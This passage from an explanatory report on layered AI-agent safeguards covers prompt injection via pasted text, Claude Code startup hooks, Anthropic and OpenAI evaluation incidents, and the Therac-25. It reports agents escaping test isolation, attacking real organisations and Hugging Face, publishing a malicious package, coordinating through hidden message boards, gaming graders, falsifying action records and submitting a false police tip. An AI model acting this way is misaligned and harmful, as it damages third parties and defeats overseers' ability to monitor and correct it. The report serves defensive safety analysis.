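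The exercise took place a month before auto mode launched, but a judge like auto mode's would have been poorly suited to catching the harmful instruction. The instruction was in a user's message, and the judge relies on those messages to determine what the user has authorised. Withholding tool results from the judge protects it from text planted in files, but not from text the user pastes in.

Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have held. A network block would have stopped the upload whatever the user wanted, and a file limit would have kept the credentials out of Claude's reach. A judge can have rules that ignore consent too, such as auto mode's later "hard deny" for sending secrets to outsiders. However, the prompt told Claude to encode the credentials first, and the judge would have to recognise them in that form. A network block wouldn't. (The 24 out of 25 is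 the result for a single prompt, so it doesn't indicate how often such tricks work in general.)

After the exercise, staff shared the prompt in the company's internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read those messages. The security team added a distinctive marker to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

Agents that delegate work face a related problem. If a main agent trusts a helper's summary more than the web page being summarized, the main agent will also put more trust in an instruction planted on that page once the helper repeats it in the summary.

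### Checks that ran too late

When a developer opens a project, Claude Code prompts them to decide whether to trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks that took effect before the user answered. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings during startup, and those settings could contain a hook, a command that runs automatically. An attacker could therefore put a hook in a shared project and run code on the computer of anyone who opened it.

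The trust prompt was supposed to prevent this, but it appeared too late. A judge wouldn't have helped either, because Claude Code itself ran the hook and the agent never proposed it as an action. Anthropic fixed all three cases by waiting to use a project's settings until the user has agreed to trust the folder.

The order of steps matters in file limits as well. A folder the user has shared can contain a link to a file elsewhere on the computer. If the software approves the link's location before following the link, the agent can reach a file outside the folder. The software has to find out where the link leads and then check that location.

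Broad approval rules cause the same problem at the action gate, because the actions they approve never reach the judge. In Ji and colleagues' test, auto mode exempted edits to project files, so even a perfect classifier would have missed those edits.

One layer can also hide activity from another. Companies considering Cowork asked why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. The isolation that confined Claude also blocked this software. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, but accepts that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

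### A sealed environment that was open

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened during tests of models' hacking skills. In a typical test, called a capture-the-flag exercise, a model must break into a simulated computer and retrieve hidden data. Developers switch off some safeguards to measure what the model can do, so the safety of the exercise depends heavily on how well the model is isolated.

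Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises run with a partner company, Irregular. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the internet without either company knowing.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. About 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before PyPI's own security systems removed it. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

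Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. It found the three incidents in July, although the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had "been largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

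In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents. The cyber classifiers shipped with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two. New monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to judge that nobody was being harmed.

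A single false assumption weakened several layers. The companies believed that the environment was sealed, so they told the model that it was, and the model's reasoning then misled the monitor. The prompt doesn't fully explain the model's behavior, though. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

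Anthropic has since added a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also asks outside testers to do the following:

- Check the network isolation before every evaluation.
- Have the model itself try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access.
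- Confirm that the task can be solved, because agents faced with an impossible task often look for a way around it.
- Write "you should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "you do not have internet access".

The last of these gives the model a reason to stop even if the isolation fails.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a similar set of tests, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's August technical report, each agent ran in its own container and was supposed to have no direct internet access. The agents installed software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally.

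The agents were also supposed to be isolated from each other. But they shared one package service, Artifactory, where they could leave files for others to find, and many of them used the same credentials. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) adds that Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. OpenAI was depending on a separation that the service didn't provide. As with Cowork's allowlist, access to a permitted service included functions that nobody had meant to grant.

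There were several warnings before the break-in:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May 13–26 | Left messages for each other in the package service; some reached the internet | An internal team observed some of this activity |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the service and scanned the internal network | Responders traced an alert to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them |
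| July 4–6 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known routes |
| July 8–9 | Built a new message board and reached the internet through a different flaw | Network controls refused one agent's first attempt, but the agent found another way out |
| July 10–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't know |
| July 19–21 | Had left suspicious traces on OpenAI's own systems | Investigated, informed Hugging Face and disclosed the incident |

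By the end, the agents had run code in 41 worker processes on Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) lists among its main findings that OpenAI did not know about the attack.

Monitoring raised alerts on June 27 and July 5, but the human response to them was weak. OpenAI's leaders in charge of incident response didn't realise at the time that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. The repairs in early July closed particular routes, but the agents found a new one within two days of the tests resuming on July 7. Some of these agents had been trained while the earlier message board was available, so they may have learned to look for one.

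Wijk and colleagues at the research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they tried to learn how to fool the program that would score them. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. A judge that relies on such records could approve an action based on a false history, much as Anthropic's monitor accepted false reasoning.

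OpenAI had switched off its production classifiers and Auto-review for the tests, so the incident doesn't show how often those judges would have failed. OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have flagged the attack as unsafe. This is plausible for such a blatant attack, but recognising an attack afterwards is easier than interrupting it in progress.

The incident also complicates a lesson Anthropic drew from its own products, where well-tested components such as virtual machines held up and the flaws were in software Anthropic had written around them. At OpenAI, the agents found previously unknown flaws in a widely used commercial service and gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted their test environment. A component that has held up against earlier attackers may still fail against hundreds of capable agents.

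OpenAI plans tighter network controls across its research systems, regular automated security testing, better alerts and monitoring of agents' reasoning. It also concludes that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another.

### When the internet was meant to be open

An agent that has deliberately been given internet access can affect real people or organisations without any failure of isolation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, gave Mythos 5 internet access, as was its normal practice. The model ran without its usual cyber safeguards, and in 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. The institute no longer provides internet access by default in such tests.

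The unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed in October happened during evaluations and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Besides using shortened links, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide.

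Anthropic says that the known cases had minimal effects and considers them much less severe than the earlier break-ins. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company still responded with a hard limit, cutting off live web access for internal evaluations. This prevents a false police tip during a test without anyone having to decide which forms are sensitive. It also means these evaluations can no longer test how Claude behaves on live websites.

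### Causes but not rates

Incident reports are a poor basis for comparing fixed limits with judges, because companies seldom report the harmful actions that either one stopped. Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful actions. The judge stops 95, a fixed limit stops four of the remaining five, and one causes an incident. The incident report will describe a failure of both safeguards, but it may not mention the 99 actions they stopped. The report would be the same if the judge had stopped ten actions and the limit had stopped 89.

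Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure how often the isolation failed, because the review covered runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet, whether or not it actually was. It also doesn't measure how often the model failed, because most runs may never have given it a reason to break into a real system.

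The count also depends on how thorough the search is. The first search missed a group of transcripts, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found no others as severe. The UK institute's figure of 9 out of 43 is a proportion, but it describes only one model in one exercise with its safeguards off.

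METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Better incident logs would help identify causes, but estimating how often each layer works would also require a record of the harmful actions it stopped.

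### Faults hidden by a lower layer

There is another reason to record the cases in which a layer held. A reliable safeguard can conceal that the layer above it has stopped working. The best-known example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between 1985 and 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. (Leveson had earlier run the experiment with 27 separately written programs.)

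The previous model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks that physically prevented the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration. The manufacturer left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, some of it carried over from earlier machines. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, the software failed to register an operator's quick correction to the treatment settings. Two patients received overdoses there in 1986, and both died.

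A physicist at the University of Chicago then found the same fault in the Therac-20. When new students learned to use that machine, they sometimes made corrections that triggered the fault, and the machine blew a fuse or tripped a circuit breaker. This could happen three times a week and then not again for months. The hardware had protected the patients, so the fault looked like a nuisance, and nobody traced it to the software until people had died on a machine without that protection.

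The office assistant could have a similar problem. Suppose 100 forged invoices for €5,000 each arrive over a year, every one on a different day. The judge reads each payment first and misses five, but the €2,000 cap blocks those. The next year, the owner switches to a new model that misses 50 of 100 similar forgeries. The cap blocks all 50, so the loss is still zero and the owner sees no difference. If the business grows and the owner raises the cap to €10,000, the same judge will let through €250,000 in forged payments a year.

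A log of payments that the judge approved and the cap refused would have revealed the problem, because the number of forgeries in it would have risen from five to 50. But if the cap runs first and ends the process, the payments it refuses never reach the judge. The owner would then have to send some of them to the judge just to test it.

Someone also has to investigate what the log contains. Therac-25 operators saw so many unexplained error messages that they got used to continuing past them. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. At OpenAI, responders correctly traced the June 27 alert to agents using the package service as a message board, but the test continued.
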